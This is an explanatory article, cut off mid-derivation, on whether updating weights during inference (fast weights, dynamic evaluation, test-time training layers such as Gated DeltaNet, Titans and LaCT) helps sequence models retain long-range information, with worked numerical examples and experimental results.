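# Whether updating weights during inference lets sequence models retain long-range information

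## What does it mean to update a model's weights while it reads?

A sequence model is a program that takes in items one after another and computes an output at each step from the items so far. In a language model, the items are tokens (words or fragments of words), and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron influences another. Developers adjust the weights during training and normally keep them fixed afterward. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the online publication Transformer, reported that deployed frontier models had frozen weights and that chatbots that seemed to remember their users were looking up notes in a separate database.

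Research dating back to the 1980s has explored models that keep changing some of their weights while they read. These changes store information about the text in the network itself, so the model doesn't need a record that grows as it reads. How much of that information lasts over a long text is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what kind of retention is meant.

### Loss and perplexity

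Researchers train language models and mostly also grade them by next-token loss. When the true token $x_t$ arrives, the loss at that position is

$$\ell_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is zero if the model gave that token a probability of 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 50 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among 50 equally likely words, so lower is better for both measures.

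Later tokens should be easier to predict than early ones because more text precedes them. If a model makes use of a long text, its perplexity should therefore keep falling as it reads further. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this on texts of 32,000 tokens in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*. Perplexity fell throughout for a Transformer, the attention-based design behind most current language models, but stopped falling after about 16,000 tokens for Mamba, a popular recurrent model.

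### Three ways to carry the past forward, and a fourth

The difference comes from the hidden state, which is whatever a model carries forward from the tokens it has read. Sun and colleagues describe every sequence layer by how its hidden state starts, how each new token changes it, and how the layer computes an output from it.

With full attention, the hidden state is a list. For each token, the layer computes a key (a vector that later tokens can match against) and a value (a vector holding what the token contributes), and appends both to the list. To process a new token, the layer compares that token's query vector with every stored key and mixes the values according to how well their keys match. Full attention is so good at finding details because nothing drops off the list. But processing token 128,000 requires scanning roughly 128,000 entries. The work per token grows in proportion to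 the length of the text, so attention over a text twice as long takes about four times as much work in total.

Sliding-window attention keeps only the most recent entries, for example the last 8,000, so computation per token stops growing once the window is full. A token that has left the window can still have some influence, because earlier layers mixed part of its content into nearby tokens, but the model can no longer attend to it directly.

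A recurrent model, such as Mamba or the older LSTM (long short-term memory network), compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size, which it overwrites at each step. Processing token 128,000 therefore takes no more compute than processing token 10. But the state then has to hold 128,000 tokens in the same space that held ten, so the model loses some of the information.

Updating weights can be seen as a fourth option or as a special case of recurrence. The hidden state still has a fixed size, but it consists of weights, which the model updates using the same sort of procedure that trained it. Training already compresses an enormous corpus into a model's weights while preserving much of the corpus's structure, so it may be able to do the same for one long document.

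### Fast weights, slow weights and two loops

Weights that change during reading are called fast weights, and those that training fixed are slow weights. In the simplest scheme the model computes a loss $\ell$ on the token it has just read and takes one step of gradient descent:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t).$$

Here $W$ stands for the fast weights, the gradient $\nabla\ell$ points in the direction that would raise the loss fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step in the opposite direction. Suppose a novel introduces a character with an unusual surname. Each time the name appears, the update makes the model slightly more likely to predict it in similar contexts. Fifty thousand tokens later, the first mention is far outside any sliding window, but the model still gives the name a higher probability than it would with frozen weights.

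These updates form the inner loop, which runs on a single input while the model is in use. This practice is generally called test-time training. The outer loop is the ordinary training that comes before. It can run the inner loop on many training texts and adjust the slow weights, including the starting values of the fast weights, until the updates help. Some researchers skip this preparation and update a model that was not trained for it.

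Methods differ in which weights they update during inference. Some change the whole network. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026), which concerns language models that act over many steps, instead adds a small pair of matrices to the model, freezes one, and updates only the other.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) gave every connection in a network two weights, whose sum was the connection's effective strength. The slow weight held long-term knowledge, and the fast weight, which they described as a "temporary overlay", decayed towards zero. They used the fast weights to restore old memories, which is not the use that interests people today. They taught a small network 100 random pairings, then five new ones, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they rehearsed only some of the original 100,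 the rest recovered almost as well in the early stages, even when they rehearsed just ten. The fast weights had temporarily cancelled the damage, and once they decayed, the newer knowledge came back.

In that system the fast weights learned by the same rule as the slow ones, only at a different speed. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, instead trained a slow network to output weight changes for a second, fast network, which served as short-term memory. In one experiment, run by a student, Klaus Bergner, a simulated driver parks in one of three slots and must later find the car. The slow network had to write the slot into the fast network's weights when the car was parked and keep it there through a random stretch of distracting inputs. It learned to do so within 6,000 time steps. In a fuller account of the method, *Learning To Control Fast-Weight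 Memories* (1992), Schmidhuber emphasized that a single weight may be enough to store information that would otherwise occupy a whole unit.

Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016) measured this storage advantage in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*. A recurrent network with $H$ units has $H$ activity values but on the order of $H^2$ connections, so a network with 20 units has 20 activity values and about 400 connections. They showed networks strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c", where the correct answer is 9, the digit that followed the letter c. With 20 units, an LSTM got 60.81% of the answers wrong, while a network with fast weights got 1.81% wrong. With 100 units, neither made any errors. The fast weights therefore supplied storage that the small network lacked, though Ba and colleagues say this toy task suited the method very well.

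A second tradition, called dynamic evaluation, came from language modeling. In its original form, the model keeps training on the test text, taking one step after every token. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2017) credits this form to *Recurrent neural network based language model* (Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues, 2010). The test is still fair because the model predicts each piece of text before training on it.

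Krause and colleagues refined the procedure. Their model predicts a short segment (five words, or twenty characters), computes the loss, updates its weights, and moves on to the next segment. They also added a pull back towards the original weights:

$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(s_i) + \lambda(\theta_g - \theta_{i-1}),$$

where $s_i$ is the segment, $\theta_g$ the weights as training left them, and $\lambda$ the rate at which old updates fade. (Their best version also scales the step and the pull separately for each weight.) Perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard set of newspaper text, fell from 57.7 to 51.1. On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, it fell from 66.1 to 44.3, a huge drop for a change that leaves the original training untouched. On a character-level Wikipedia test, updating only 250,000 added numbers in place of all 46 million weights still delivered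 about two-thirds of the gain.

A drop like that shows less memory than one might think. Krause and colleagues compared their method with a neural cache, which stores past network states and the words that followed them, and raises the probability of those words when a similar state recurs. On Penn Treebank, the cache reached 52.8 from a nearly identical starting point, so any method that tracked recent words could have achieved a good part of that gain. WikiText-2 is the more interesting case because the cache only reached 52.0 there. Krause and colleagues attribute the larger gain to regularities that run across neighbouring articles, which the dataset leaves in their original order.

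*Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) extended the procedure from recurrent networks to Transformer-XL, a Transformer built for longer texts. By the time of *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (2024), the motivation had shifted towards memory, because weights can hold information from beyond the context window and seem particularly suited to handling changes of style or topic. Dynamic evaluation mostly lacked an outer loop. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) point out in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* that its models had been trained to predict well without updates rather than after them.

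### What happens when the text ends

Updates to a model's weights can be resetting or persistent. Resetting updates are discarded after a task. For example, a model asked to summarize a 300-page report updates its fast weights as it reads, writes the summary, and then undoes the changes, so the next user gets the original model. Persistent updates stay in the weights. If a company retrains its chatbot every hour on fresh news, an example that Tandon and colleagues use, what it learned at nine o'clock is still in its weights at noon for every user. Persistent updates can also belong to a single user, as when an assistant keeps in its weights the corrections its owner made last week.

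An update that is reset after each input can do harm only within that input. A persistent update can use identical arithmetic, but its changes can accumulate, overwrite older knowledge, and leave the developer with a model that nobody has tested in its present form. A model can also fall between the two. Krause and colleagues' model carried its changes from one Wikipedia article into the next, but a pull towards the original weights made them fade gradually.

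### Three kinds of retention

People who claim that a model "remembers" a long text may mean any of the following.

- **Better prediction.** The earlier text lowers the model's loss on later text. The measure is an average over many tokens.
- **Exact recall.** The model can return a particular fact from the text, such as a number or a name, when someone asks for it. The answer is right or wrong.
- **Keeping a commitment.** An instruction, constraint or promise from early in the text still governs what the model does later, at the point where it applies and usually without a reminder.

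A model might assist a buyer through a contract negotiation that runs to 100,000 tokens of emails and drafts. Near the start, the supplier offers a unit price of €41.35, and the buyer instructs the model never to accept an exclusivity clause. By the end, the fast weights have absorbed the parties' names, the defined terms, the numbering of the clauses, and the supplier's habit of opening every concession with a complaint. The model predicts each new email much better than it did at first. But when the buyer asks what the first price was, the model answers €43.50, which is plausible but wrong. Later, it drafts a reply that accepts exclusivity in return for faster delivery, because similar negotiations often go that way.

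Either failure would barely change the average loss. Suppose the price takes up five tokens, and forgetting it adds a severe 10 to the loss on each one. Averaged over 100,000 tokens, that is an increase of 0.0005. Tandon and colleagues treat a difference of 0.001 between versions of their own method as statistically insignificant.

Their results show the same split in real models. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to update part of its weights on the text it reads. At a length of 128,000 tokens, its loss was lower than a full-attention model's at every position in the text. They then ran a needle test, in which a model must retrieve a short string hidden in a long text. At 128,000 tokens, the full-attention model returned a hidden pass-key 99% of the time, compared with 6% for the model that updates its weights.

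Recalling an instruction is also different from following it. The model in the negotiation might quote the buyer's instruction word for word on request and still draft the exclusivity clause, because nothing prompted it to look up the instruction while drafting. Or it might have learned to consistently reject exclusivity without being able to identify who asked for that or when. A needle test would pass the model in the first case and fail it in the second, even though it follows the instruction only in the second.

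## How does a layer write what it reads into its own weights?

A gradient step needs a loss, and the choice of loss determines what ends up in the weights. Most designs give each layer its own loss, which is low when the layer can produce a token's value vector from its key vector. Researchers call this key-value binding, or TTT-KVB. Attention computes the same two vectors for every token and keeps them. A key-value-binding layer instead uses them once as a training example for a small model inside the layer, with the key as the input and the value as the correct answer, and then discards them.

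### One token, step by step

In the version that Sun and colleagues describe, the layer does four things with a token's vector $x_t$:

1. It multiplies $x_t$ by three matrices to get a key $k_t = \theta_K x_t$, a value $v_t = \theta_V x_t$ and a query $q_t = \theta_Q x_t$.
2. It feeds the key to the inner model $f$, whose weights are the fast weights $W$, and measures how far the output is from the value: $\ell(W; x_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(k_t; W) - v_t \rVert^2$.
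3. It takes a gradient step on that loss: $W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t)$.
4. It feeds the query to the updated inner model and passes the result, $z_t = f(q_t; W_t)$, on to the rest of the network.

(Sun and colleagues leave out the ½, which only rescales the learning rate.)

The three matrices are slow weights, which the outer loop trains along with the rest of the network to predict the next token. This requires differentiating through the inner gradient steps. Sun and colleagues started with a simpler task, in which the inner model reconstructs the whole token from a corrupted copy, but not everything about a token is worth remembering. Trainable matrices let the outer loop learn keys and values that help prediction, without anyone specifying what a good key looks like.

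Because the query is separate from the key, the layer can write information under one description and look it up under another. In the contract negotiation, the layer would ideally write €41.35 under a key that means something like "supplier's first price", and a question about the price 90,000 tokens later would produce a query close to that key. Researchers dispute whether trained layers work this way.

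### Two rules for writing

The simplest inner model is a single matrix, $f(k; W) = Wk$. The gradient of the loss is then $(Wk - v)\,k^\top$, a matrix in which each entry is one component of the error times one component of the key. Putting this into the gradient step gives

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \eta_t\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top.$$

The layer uses the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. It looks up the value the memory currently returns for the key, subtracts that from the new value, and writes only the difference, so nothing changes if the memory already returns the right value.

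Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, brought the rule into Transformer-like models, arriving at it by asking how a layer could edit what it had stored. Their layer retrieves the old value, blends it with the new one, removes the old value from the matrix, and writes the blend. These steps reduce to the formula above, where $\eta_t$ is the new value's share of the blend. The layer computes $\eta_t$ from the token, so it can replace the old value completely for some tokens and barely change it for others.

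A different rule follows if the layer always computes the gradient at its starting weights and those weights are zero. The memory then returns nothing for any key, so the error is the whole value, and with a learning rate of 1 the update becomes

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top.$$

The layer adds every pair at full strength, whatever the memory already holds. Reading out with a query gives

$$z_t = W_t q_t = \sum_{s \le t} v_s\,(k_s^\top q_t),$$

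which is a sum of all past values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. This is linear attention: ordinary attention without the softmax, the operation that turns match scores into positive weights summing to 1 and favours the strongest matches. Sun and colleagues prove the equivalence as a theorem.

Schlag and colleagues reached the same formula by removing the softmax from attention. They pointed out that, apart from normalization, the result matches a fast-weight memory that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. Linear attention therefore counts as updating weights during inference, even though nothing in its usual implementation looks like training.

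A third derivation starts from the loss $-v^\top W k$, which falls as the output lines up with the value. Its gradient with respect to $W$ is $-v k^\top$ no matter what $W$ contains, so a matrix memory with this loss always writes additively and cannot correct errors, which would require a loss that measures them.

### What happens when keys overlap

Suppose the memory is two numbers, a key is a pair of numbers, and a value is a single number. The supplier quotes 3 for bolts and then 1 for screws. The key for bolts is (1, 0) and the key for screws is (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6, so they are not at right angles, as one might expect for similar items. The fast weights start at (0, 0) and the learning rate is 1.

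Both rules store the bolts the same way. The memory returns 0, so the error is 3 and the weights become (3, 0). Although nothing has been stored for the screws yet, the memory returns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for their key, because it overlaps with the key for bolts. The additive rule adds 1 × (0.6, 0.8) regardless of this output. The delta rule computes an error of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and adds −0.8 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (−0.48, −0.64).

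| | Final weights | Price returned for bolts | Price returned for screws |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prices | | 3 | 1 |
| Additive rule | (3.6, 0.8) | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Delta rule | (2.52, −0.64) | 2.52 | 1 |

With the additive rule, reading one price also adds the other price multiplied by the overlap between their keys. The result is 0.6 too high for bolts (0.6 × 1) and 1.8 too high for screws (0.6 × 3). Schlag and colleagues note that this error, called interference, disappears only when the keys are at right angles to each other, and a space of $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ such keys.

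The delta rule gets the screws exactly right but makes the answer for bolts less accurate. Correcting the answer for one key changes the answer for every key that overlaps with it, so later writes gradually erode older pairs. The newest pair is always correct here because the learning rate is 1 and the keys have length 1. The wrong answer for bolts, 2.52, looks like an ordinary price, so the output gives no sign that a later write has damaged it. This is one way a model could confidently quote the wrong first offer.

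Two numbers are enough to store both pairs, since the weights (3, −1) return 3 for bolts and 1 for screws. The delta rule would converge on these weights if it went over the pairs repeatedly, but the layer reads each token only once. So some of the loss in this example comes from learning in a single pass rather than from a lack of space.

The delta rule's advantage is much clearer when a fact changes. If the supplier raises the price of bolts from 3 to 5 before mentioning screws, the delta rule replaces 3 with 5, while the additive rule adds the two prices and returns 8.

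### A forget gate

Even an error-correcting memory fills up with material that no longer matters. One remedy is to shrink the old weights a little at each step. Mamba2, a 2024 successor to the recurrent model Mamba, does this with an additive write:

$$W_t = \gamma_t W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top,$$

where $\gamma_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and the layer computes it from the current token. The trouble is that everything fades at the same rate, so the model can't drop one outdated pair without weakening all the others. The delta rule has the opposite trouble. It edits precisely, but it edits one key at a time, so it is slow to clear the memory when the text moves on to a new subject.

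Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined the two. Their model, Gated DeltaNet, first fades the memory and then writes the error that remains:

$$W_t = \gamma_t W_{t-1} + \eta_t\,(v_t - \gamma_t W_{t-1} k_t)\,k_t^\top.$$

When $\gamma_t$ is near 1, the update is the plain delta rule, and when $\gamma_t$ is near 0, it erases the existing memory. "Gated Delta Networks" (2024) reported that the gated model beat Mamba2 and the ungated model, DeltaNet, at language modeling and at retrieving information from the context.

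The gate does not help the memory recall the bolts, though. If $\gamma_t$ is 0.5 when the screws arrive, the weights end at (1.56, 0.08), and the memory returns 1 for screws and only 1.56 for bolts. Forgetting helps when the old pairs mostly interfere with new ones. Long-range retention is difficult because the layer sets the gate while reading, before anyone has asked a question.

A gate that keeps 99.99% of the memory at each token leaves less than 0.005% of the original memory after 100,000 tokens. To keep half, the gate would have to average about 0.999993. This doesn't rule out long memories, because a trained gate varies from token to token and can stay very close to 1 for long stretches. But over texts this long, tiny differences in the gate determine whether any of an early instruction is retained.

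The review *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) expresses the recurrent models Mamba2, Gated DeltaNet, RetNet, Gated Linear Attention (GLA) and the mLSTM as fast-weight models with different update rules. GLA, for instance, gives each row of the fast-weight matrix its own decay rate, which makes forgetting somewhat more selective.

### A network as the memory

A matrix can only represent a linear relation between keys and values. If the true relation bends, no setting of the matrix will fit it, however often the layer updates. Sun and colleagues therefore let the inner model be any neural network and built two versions. TTT-Linear keeps a matrix. TTT-MLP uses a two-layer network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) whose middle layer is four times as wide as its input. Both wrap the inner model in the same way,

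$$f(x) = x + \mathrm{LN}(f_{\text{res}}(x)),$$

where $f_{\text{res}}$ is the matrix or the MLP and LN is layer normalization, which rescales the output to a standard size so that repeated updates don't blow it up. The outer loop also trains the starting weights $W_0$ and a vector that sets the learning rate for each token.

The architecture comparisons in "Learning to (Learn at Test Time)" (2024) are now dated, but one of its experiments is still instructive. It converted a 125-million-parameter model from linear attention to TTT-Linear one change at a time. Perplexity started at 15.23 and fell to 14.05 with normalization and the added $x$ in the formula. The layer had been computing all 2,048 gradients at its starting weights. Computing them at fresh weights every 16 tokens lowered perplexity to 12.35, the largest gain from any single change. This change let the layer write errors relative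 to what it had recently stored, which is also the difference between the two rows in the table. Learned learning rates then lowered perplexity to 11.99, and a surrounding architecture borrowed from Mamba lowered it to 11.09.

With equal compute, TTT-MLP predicted worse than TTT-Linear on short texts and better on long ones. Sun and colleagues attribute this to TTT-MLP's larger memory, which is wasted until there is enough text to fill it. TTT-MLP was also slow in practice because it moved a lot of data to and from the chip's memory.

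The framework also covers ordinary attention. If the inner "model" stores every training example and answers a query with an average of the stored values, weighted by similarity, the layer computes exactly what attention computes. The main design choice is therefore what kind of learner to put inside the layer, and attention uses one that keeps every example without compressing it.

### Titans: surprise, momentum and decay

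Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, also use an MLP as the memory but give it a more elaborate update. They start from the observation that people remember events that violate their expectations, and they measure surprise by the gradient of the key-value loss. (They describe it as the gradient with respect to the input, but their formula subtracts it from the memory's weights, so it has to be the gradient with respect to those weights.) For a matrix memory this gradient is the error times the key, so "surprise" is a new name for a term that the delta rule already contains. What Titans adds is a momentum term $S_t$ that carries past surprise forward, plus a decay like the forget gate:

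$$S_t = \mu_t S_{t-1} - \eta_t\,\nabla\ell(W_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad W_t = \gamma_t W_{t-1} + S_t.$$

The layer computes all three factors from the current token. Setting $\mu_t$ to 0 drops the accumulated surprise, which might be useful when the subject changes.

Behrouz and colleagues use momentum because the plain gradient can become tiny after a few very surprising tokens, and the memory then fails to store what comes next. People, by contrast, tend to remember the whole period around a shocking event.

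The mechanism matches this story only loosely. Suppose the bolts arrive with a learning rate of 0.5 and a momentum factor of 0.5, there is no decay, and later keys don't overlap with (1, 0). The memory returns 1.5 for bolts at first, then 2.25, then 2.63, and approaches 3, because momentum spreads the write over several steps. With a learning rate of 1, the same momentum would make the memory overshoot and approach 6. But $S_{t-1}$ contains the surprising pair, not the pairs that follow it, so those get a stronger write only if the layer has learned to raise $\eta_t$ for them.

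Titans also needs attention for the recent text, and Behrouz and colleagues try three ways of combining attention with the memory. In each, the model puts a few trained vectors $P$ in front of the input. These vectors are the same for every text and hold knowledge about the task.

*Memory as context* cuts the text into segments. For a segment $X$, the model queries the memory to get $h = f(q_X; W)$ and runs attention over everything side by side:

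$$y = \mathrm{Attn}([\,P \,\Vert\, h \,\Vert\, X\,]).$$

After attention produces $y$, the layer updates its memory on $y$, reads the memory again with $y$, and uses the result to gate the output. Attention processes the retrieved material alongside the current text, so it can filter out whatever is irrelevant. It also filters what the model stores, because the memory receives only attention's output.

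*Memory as gate* runs sliding-window attention and the memory in parallel on the same input $\tilde{x} = [\,P \,\Vert\, x\,]$ and multiplies their outputs through a non-linear gate, $o = \mathrm{SWA}(\tilde{x}) \otimes f(\tilde{x})$. The memory learns from every token because nothing filters its input.

*Memory as layer* applies sliding-window attention to the memory layer's output, $o = \mathrm{SWA}(f(\tilde{x}))$. This is the most common arrangement in earlier hybrid models. Its drawback is that if the memory layer distorts a number, attention has no accurate copy to use, although in practice a connection that bypasses the layer carries some of the original input.

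In these models, a correct answer about something 500 tokens back may come entirely from the attention window, so it doesn't by itself show that the fast weights stored the information.

### Why the updates come in chunks

Updating the weights after every token is slow because the updates must run in order. To compute the gradient for token 500, the layer needs the weights from the update on token 499, which depend on the update on token 498, and so on. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast because they do thousands of operations at once, so a strict sequence leaves most of the chip idle.

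When the memory is a matrix, Yang and colleagues process the text in blocks. They use an algebraic identity that needs only a few large matrix multiplications to compute exactly the weights that the token-by-token rule would have produced. The identity relies on the update being linear in the old weights, so it does not apply when the memory is an MLP.

Sun and colleagues therefore used an approximation. They divided the text into chunks of $b$ tokens and computed every gradient in a chunk at the weights from the end of the previous chunk. These gradients don't depend on one another, so the GPU can compute them together, and adding them up takes little computation. They chose $b = 16$ as a compromise between speed and quality. They also rearranged the computation to avoid building each token's gradient matrix, which made training more than five times faster.

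This was still far too slow, according to Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Done Right*. They found that layers that update every 16 to 64 tokens often use less than 5% of a GPU's peak arithmetic. The reason is memory traffic. Multiplying $b$ token vectors by an $h \times h$ matrix of fast weights takes $2h^2b$ operations, but the chip also has to move the matrix and the vectors, which comes to $2h^2 + 4hb$ bytes. The ratio is

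$$r = \frac{2h^2 b}{2h^2 + 4hb} = \frac{b}{1 + 2b/h}.$$

An H100, a widely used data-center GPU, needs about 290 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. With $h$ = 1,024 and chunks of 16 tokens, $r$ is 15.5, about 5% of that. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, $r$ is about 410, so the arithmetic units can run at full speed.

LaCT (large-chunk test-time training) uses chunks of about 2,000 to 1 million tokens and reaches up to 70% utilization on an A100, an older GPU. It also allows much larger memories. Fast weights can make up 40% of the model's weights, compared with 0.1% to 5% in earlier methods. The LaCT model processed a set of 48 images, about 196,000 tokens, in 1.4 seconds, while a full-attention model took 16.1 seconds.

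LaCT's inner model is a gated MLP with three matrices, $f_W(x) = W_2\,[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1 x) \circ (W_3 x)]$, where SiLU is a smooth activation function and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. Its loss is the alignment loss, $-f_W(k)^\top v$. That loss has no point at which the value counts as fully stored, and making the weights larger keeps lowering it, so LaCT rescales the weights to a fixed length after each update:

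$$W \leftarrow \mathrm{normalize}\Bigl(W - \mathrm{Muon}\Bigl(\nabla_W \sum_{i=1}^{b} \eta_i\,\ell_i\Bigr)\Bigr).$$

Muon is an optimizer that evens out a gradient matrix, so that a direction only a few tokens contribute to gets roughly as large a step as one that thousands contribute to. It performed better than plain gradient descent and momentum in the reported tests. It also discards the gradient's overall size. The learning rates $\eta_i$ can still favour one token over another within a chunk, but a chunk full of surprising tokens no longer changes the weights more than a predictable one does. Titans was designed so that surprising input would change the weights more.

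### What a large chunk loses

The bolts and screws show the cost. Put both quotes in the same chunk, start from zero, and use the squared-error loss. The layer computes both errors against an empty memory, gets 3 and 1, and adds the two writes. The weights end at (3.6, 0.8). Within a chunk, the delta rule has turned back into the additive rule. If the supplier raises the price of bolts from 3 to 5 inside one chunk, the memory ends up with 8. Later chunks can correct the error, but only if they mention bolts again. (LaCT's rescaling and Muon change the numbers, but they can't recover which quote came last.)

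Adding up the gradients over a chunk also discards the order of its contents, so LaCT treats each chunk as an unordered set. This is harmless for a collection of photographs but quite damaging for text. In a language model, the layer must also compute the outputs for a whole chunk before it updates, because otherwise the early tokens would read from weights that already contained the words they are supposed to predict. A token therefore gets no information from the fast weights about the rest of its own chunk. To compensate, Zhang and colleagues add sliding-window attention, with a window as long as the chunk (2,048 or 4,096 tokens in their language models).

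In the LaCT paper's own comparison, a LaCT model with a matrix memory the same size as GLA's predicted text worse than GLA, which updates after every token. LaCT did better than GLA once it had a non-linear memory six times as large and the Muon optimizer. For language, then, large chunks make the write cruder but improve prediction by allowing a larger memory.

The weights can also drift from chunk to chunk. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training*, work on rendering new views of a moving scene from video, and they argue that LaCT's unrestrained updates overfit and forget there. After each update they pull the weights back towards a set of anchor weights $W^{*}$:

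$$W_{c+1} = W'_c - \lambda F_c \circ (W'_c - W^{*}_c),$$

where $W'_c$ is the result of the ordinary update on chunk $c$, and $F_c$ estimates how important each weight has been so far. Important weights get a stronger pull. Krause and colleagues used a similar pull in dynamic evaluation, but towards the weights that training had left. The anchor here is a running average of the fast weights, so it slowly takes in the scene as well.

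With four chunks, image fidelity rose from 26.9 to 29.9 decibels. It reached only 28.3 with a fixed anchor, so slightly more than half of the gain came from letting the anchor move. Ma and colleagues write that LaCT works best on this kind of task with a single chunk, but in the same experiment it scored higher with four chunks (26.9) than with one (26.0). The experiment does show clearly that the outer loop has to train on the chunk schedule used at test time, because a model trained with one chunk and tested with four scored only 22.0, even with the pull. None of this involved language, and whether the same method would help a text model is an open question.

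### Getting the order back

*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) recovers part of what large chunks lose. The method, E²-TTT, uses the same update as Titans, with a learning rate, a momentum factor and a decay factor for every token, but it computes all the gradients at the weights $W_0$ from the start of the chunk:

$$S_t = \mu_t S_{t-1} + \eta_t G_t, \qquad W_t = \gamma_t W_{t-1} + S_t, \qquad G_t = -\nabla\ell(W_0; x_t).$$

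Run as written, this would still be a sequence of steps, each with its own large matrices to store. But the factors are single numbers, and none of them depends on the fast weights. It is therefore possible to work out in advance how much of each token's gradient will survive to the end of a chunk of $C$ tokens. Token $t$ contributes $c_t G_t$, with

$$c_t = \eta_t \sum_{j=t}^{C} \Bigl(\prod_{i=t+1}^{j} \mu_i\Bigr)\Bigl(\prod_{i=j+1}^{C} \gamma_i\Bigr).$$

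Each term of the sum follows the gradient as it waits in the momentum until step $j$, enters the weights, and then decays until the end of the chunk. For a chunk of two tokens with $\eta = 1$, $\mu = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and no momentum from before, the result is

$$W_2 = 0.81\,W_0 + 1.4\,G_1 + G_2.$$

Swapping the two tokens now gives different weights. LaCT would weight both gradients equally because it applies a single averaged momentum factor to the whole chunk. The extra computation is only one more weighted sum per chunk, using gradients that LaCT already computes and discards. Over 65,536 tokens, the shortcut matched the step-by-step calculation to within rounding error.

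The shortcut exactly reproduces a rule that computes all of a chunk's gradients from the weights at the start of the chunk, not one that updates the weights after every token. Two quotes for bolts in the same chunk count by different amounts, but the second can't correct the first. In the example above, the earlier quote counts for more (1.4 against 1). The layer also computes its outputs from the chunk-start weights, so E²-TTT relies on a 512-token attention window for recent information.

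An ablation with models of 1.3 billion parameters suggests that per-token momentum and decay factors matter for recall even when they barely affect perplexity. When the researchers replaced these factors with their averages over each chunk, accuracy on a simple needle test at about the training length fell from 95.6% to 25.2%, while perplexity on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word the model must predict, improved slightly from 15.8 to 15.6. Averaging can't be the whole explanation for the drop in accuracy, because LaCT's rule also averages its momentum and scored 99.8% on the same test in the same architecture.

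## Do these layers store and look up what they read?

The design of key-value binding suggests a simple account of what the layer does: each update stores a value under its key, and a query later looks the value up. Zhang and colleagues explain LaCT's inner loss in these terms, as a way to pack attention's growing list of keys and values into a memory of fixed size as accurately as possible. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) presents the same idea as a regression problem. After $t$ tokens, the memory should be the function $m$ that minimizes

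$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \lVert v_i - m(k_i)\rVert^2,$$

and retrieval means evaluating $m$ at a query.

If these layers store key-value pairs and look them up, fitting the pairs more closely should improve the model, and learning to get them wrong should ruin it. The model should also depend heavily on the queries, since the layer uses them for lookup. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, and all of them failed.

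### Four experiments

Liu and colleagues mostly used LaCT. They trained a 760-million-parameter language model on web text and measured its perplexity on books at a length of 32,000 tokens. They also trained a smaller LaCT model that renders a scene from new viewpoints, and ViTTT, an image classifier with fast weights.

First, they varied the number of gradient steps a trained model takes at inference. More steps lowered the inner loss, as expected, but made both LaCT models steadily worse at their tasks.

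This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rest of the network had learned to work with a layer that takes a set number of steps. Changing that number can hurt even if the memory becomes more accurate. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to a mismatch between training and testing. Extra steps can also improve recall, at least in a memory built quite differently from LaCT's. *GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026) stores a text by running gradient descent on a few vectors in front of the model's input, with the weights frozen. In a model trained with two steps, extra steps at test time lowered the inner loss and raised the share of stored values that the model returned correctly.

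Liu and colleagues flipped the sign of every update and retrained the models from scratch. Each update then increases the inner loss instead of reducing it, which makes the memory worse at returning the value. Perplexity was still slightly better, at 16.19 compared with the ordinary model's 16.43.

They also plotted the queries and keys of a trained view-synthesis model using t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional vectors to points on a plane and generally keeps neighbours together. Queries and keys formed separate clouds in layer after layer. An inner network trained on keys therefore receives queries unlike its training data. Finally, they read the memory with each token's key instead of its query, which gave a perplexity of 16.18.

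| | Language model (perplexity, lower is better) | View synthesis (decibels, higher is better) | Image classifier (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61 |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18 |

The table in the paper has no error bars, so the small improvements may mean nothing. What needs explaining is why nothing collapsed.

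### Rewriting the layer as linear attention

Liu and colleagues' explanation starts from the last layer of the inner network. Write the inner model as $f(x) = W\phi(x)$, where $W$ is the last matrix and $\phi$ stands for everything before it. Whatever the loss, its gradient with respect to $W$ is the gradient at the output times the features of the key. One step therefore gives

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + g_t\,\phi_{t-1}(k_t)^\top, \qquad g_t = -\eta\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f(k_t)}.$$

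The subscript on $\phi$ is there because the earlier layers can change too. Adding up all the steps and reading with a query gives

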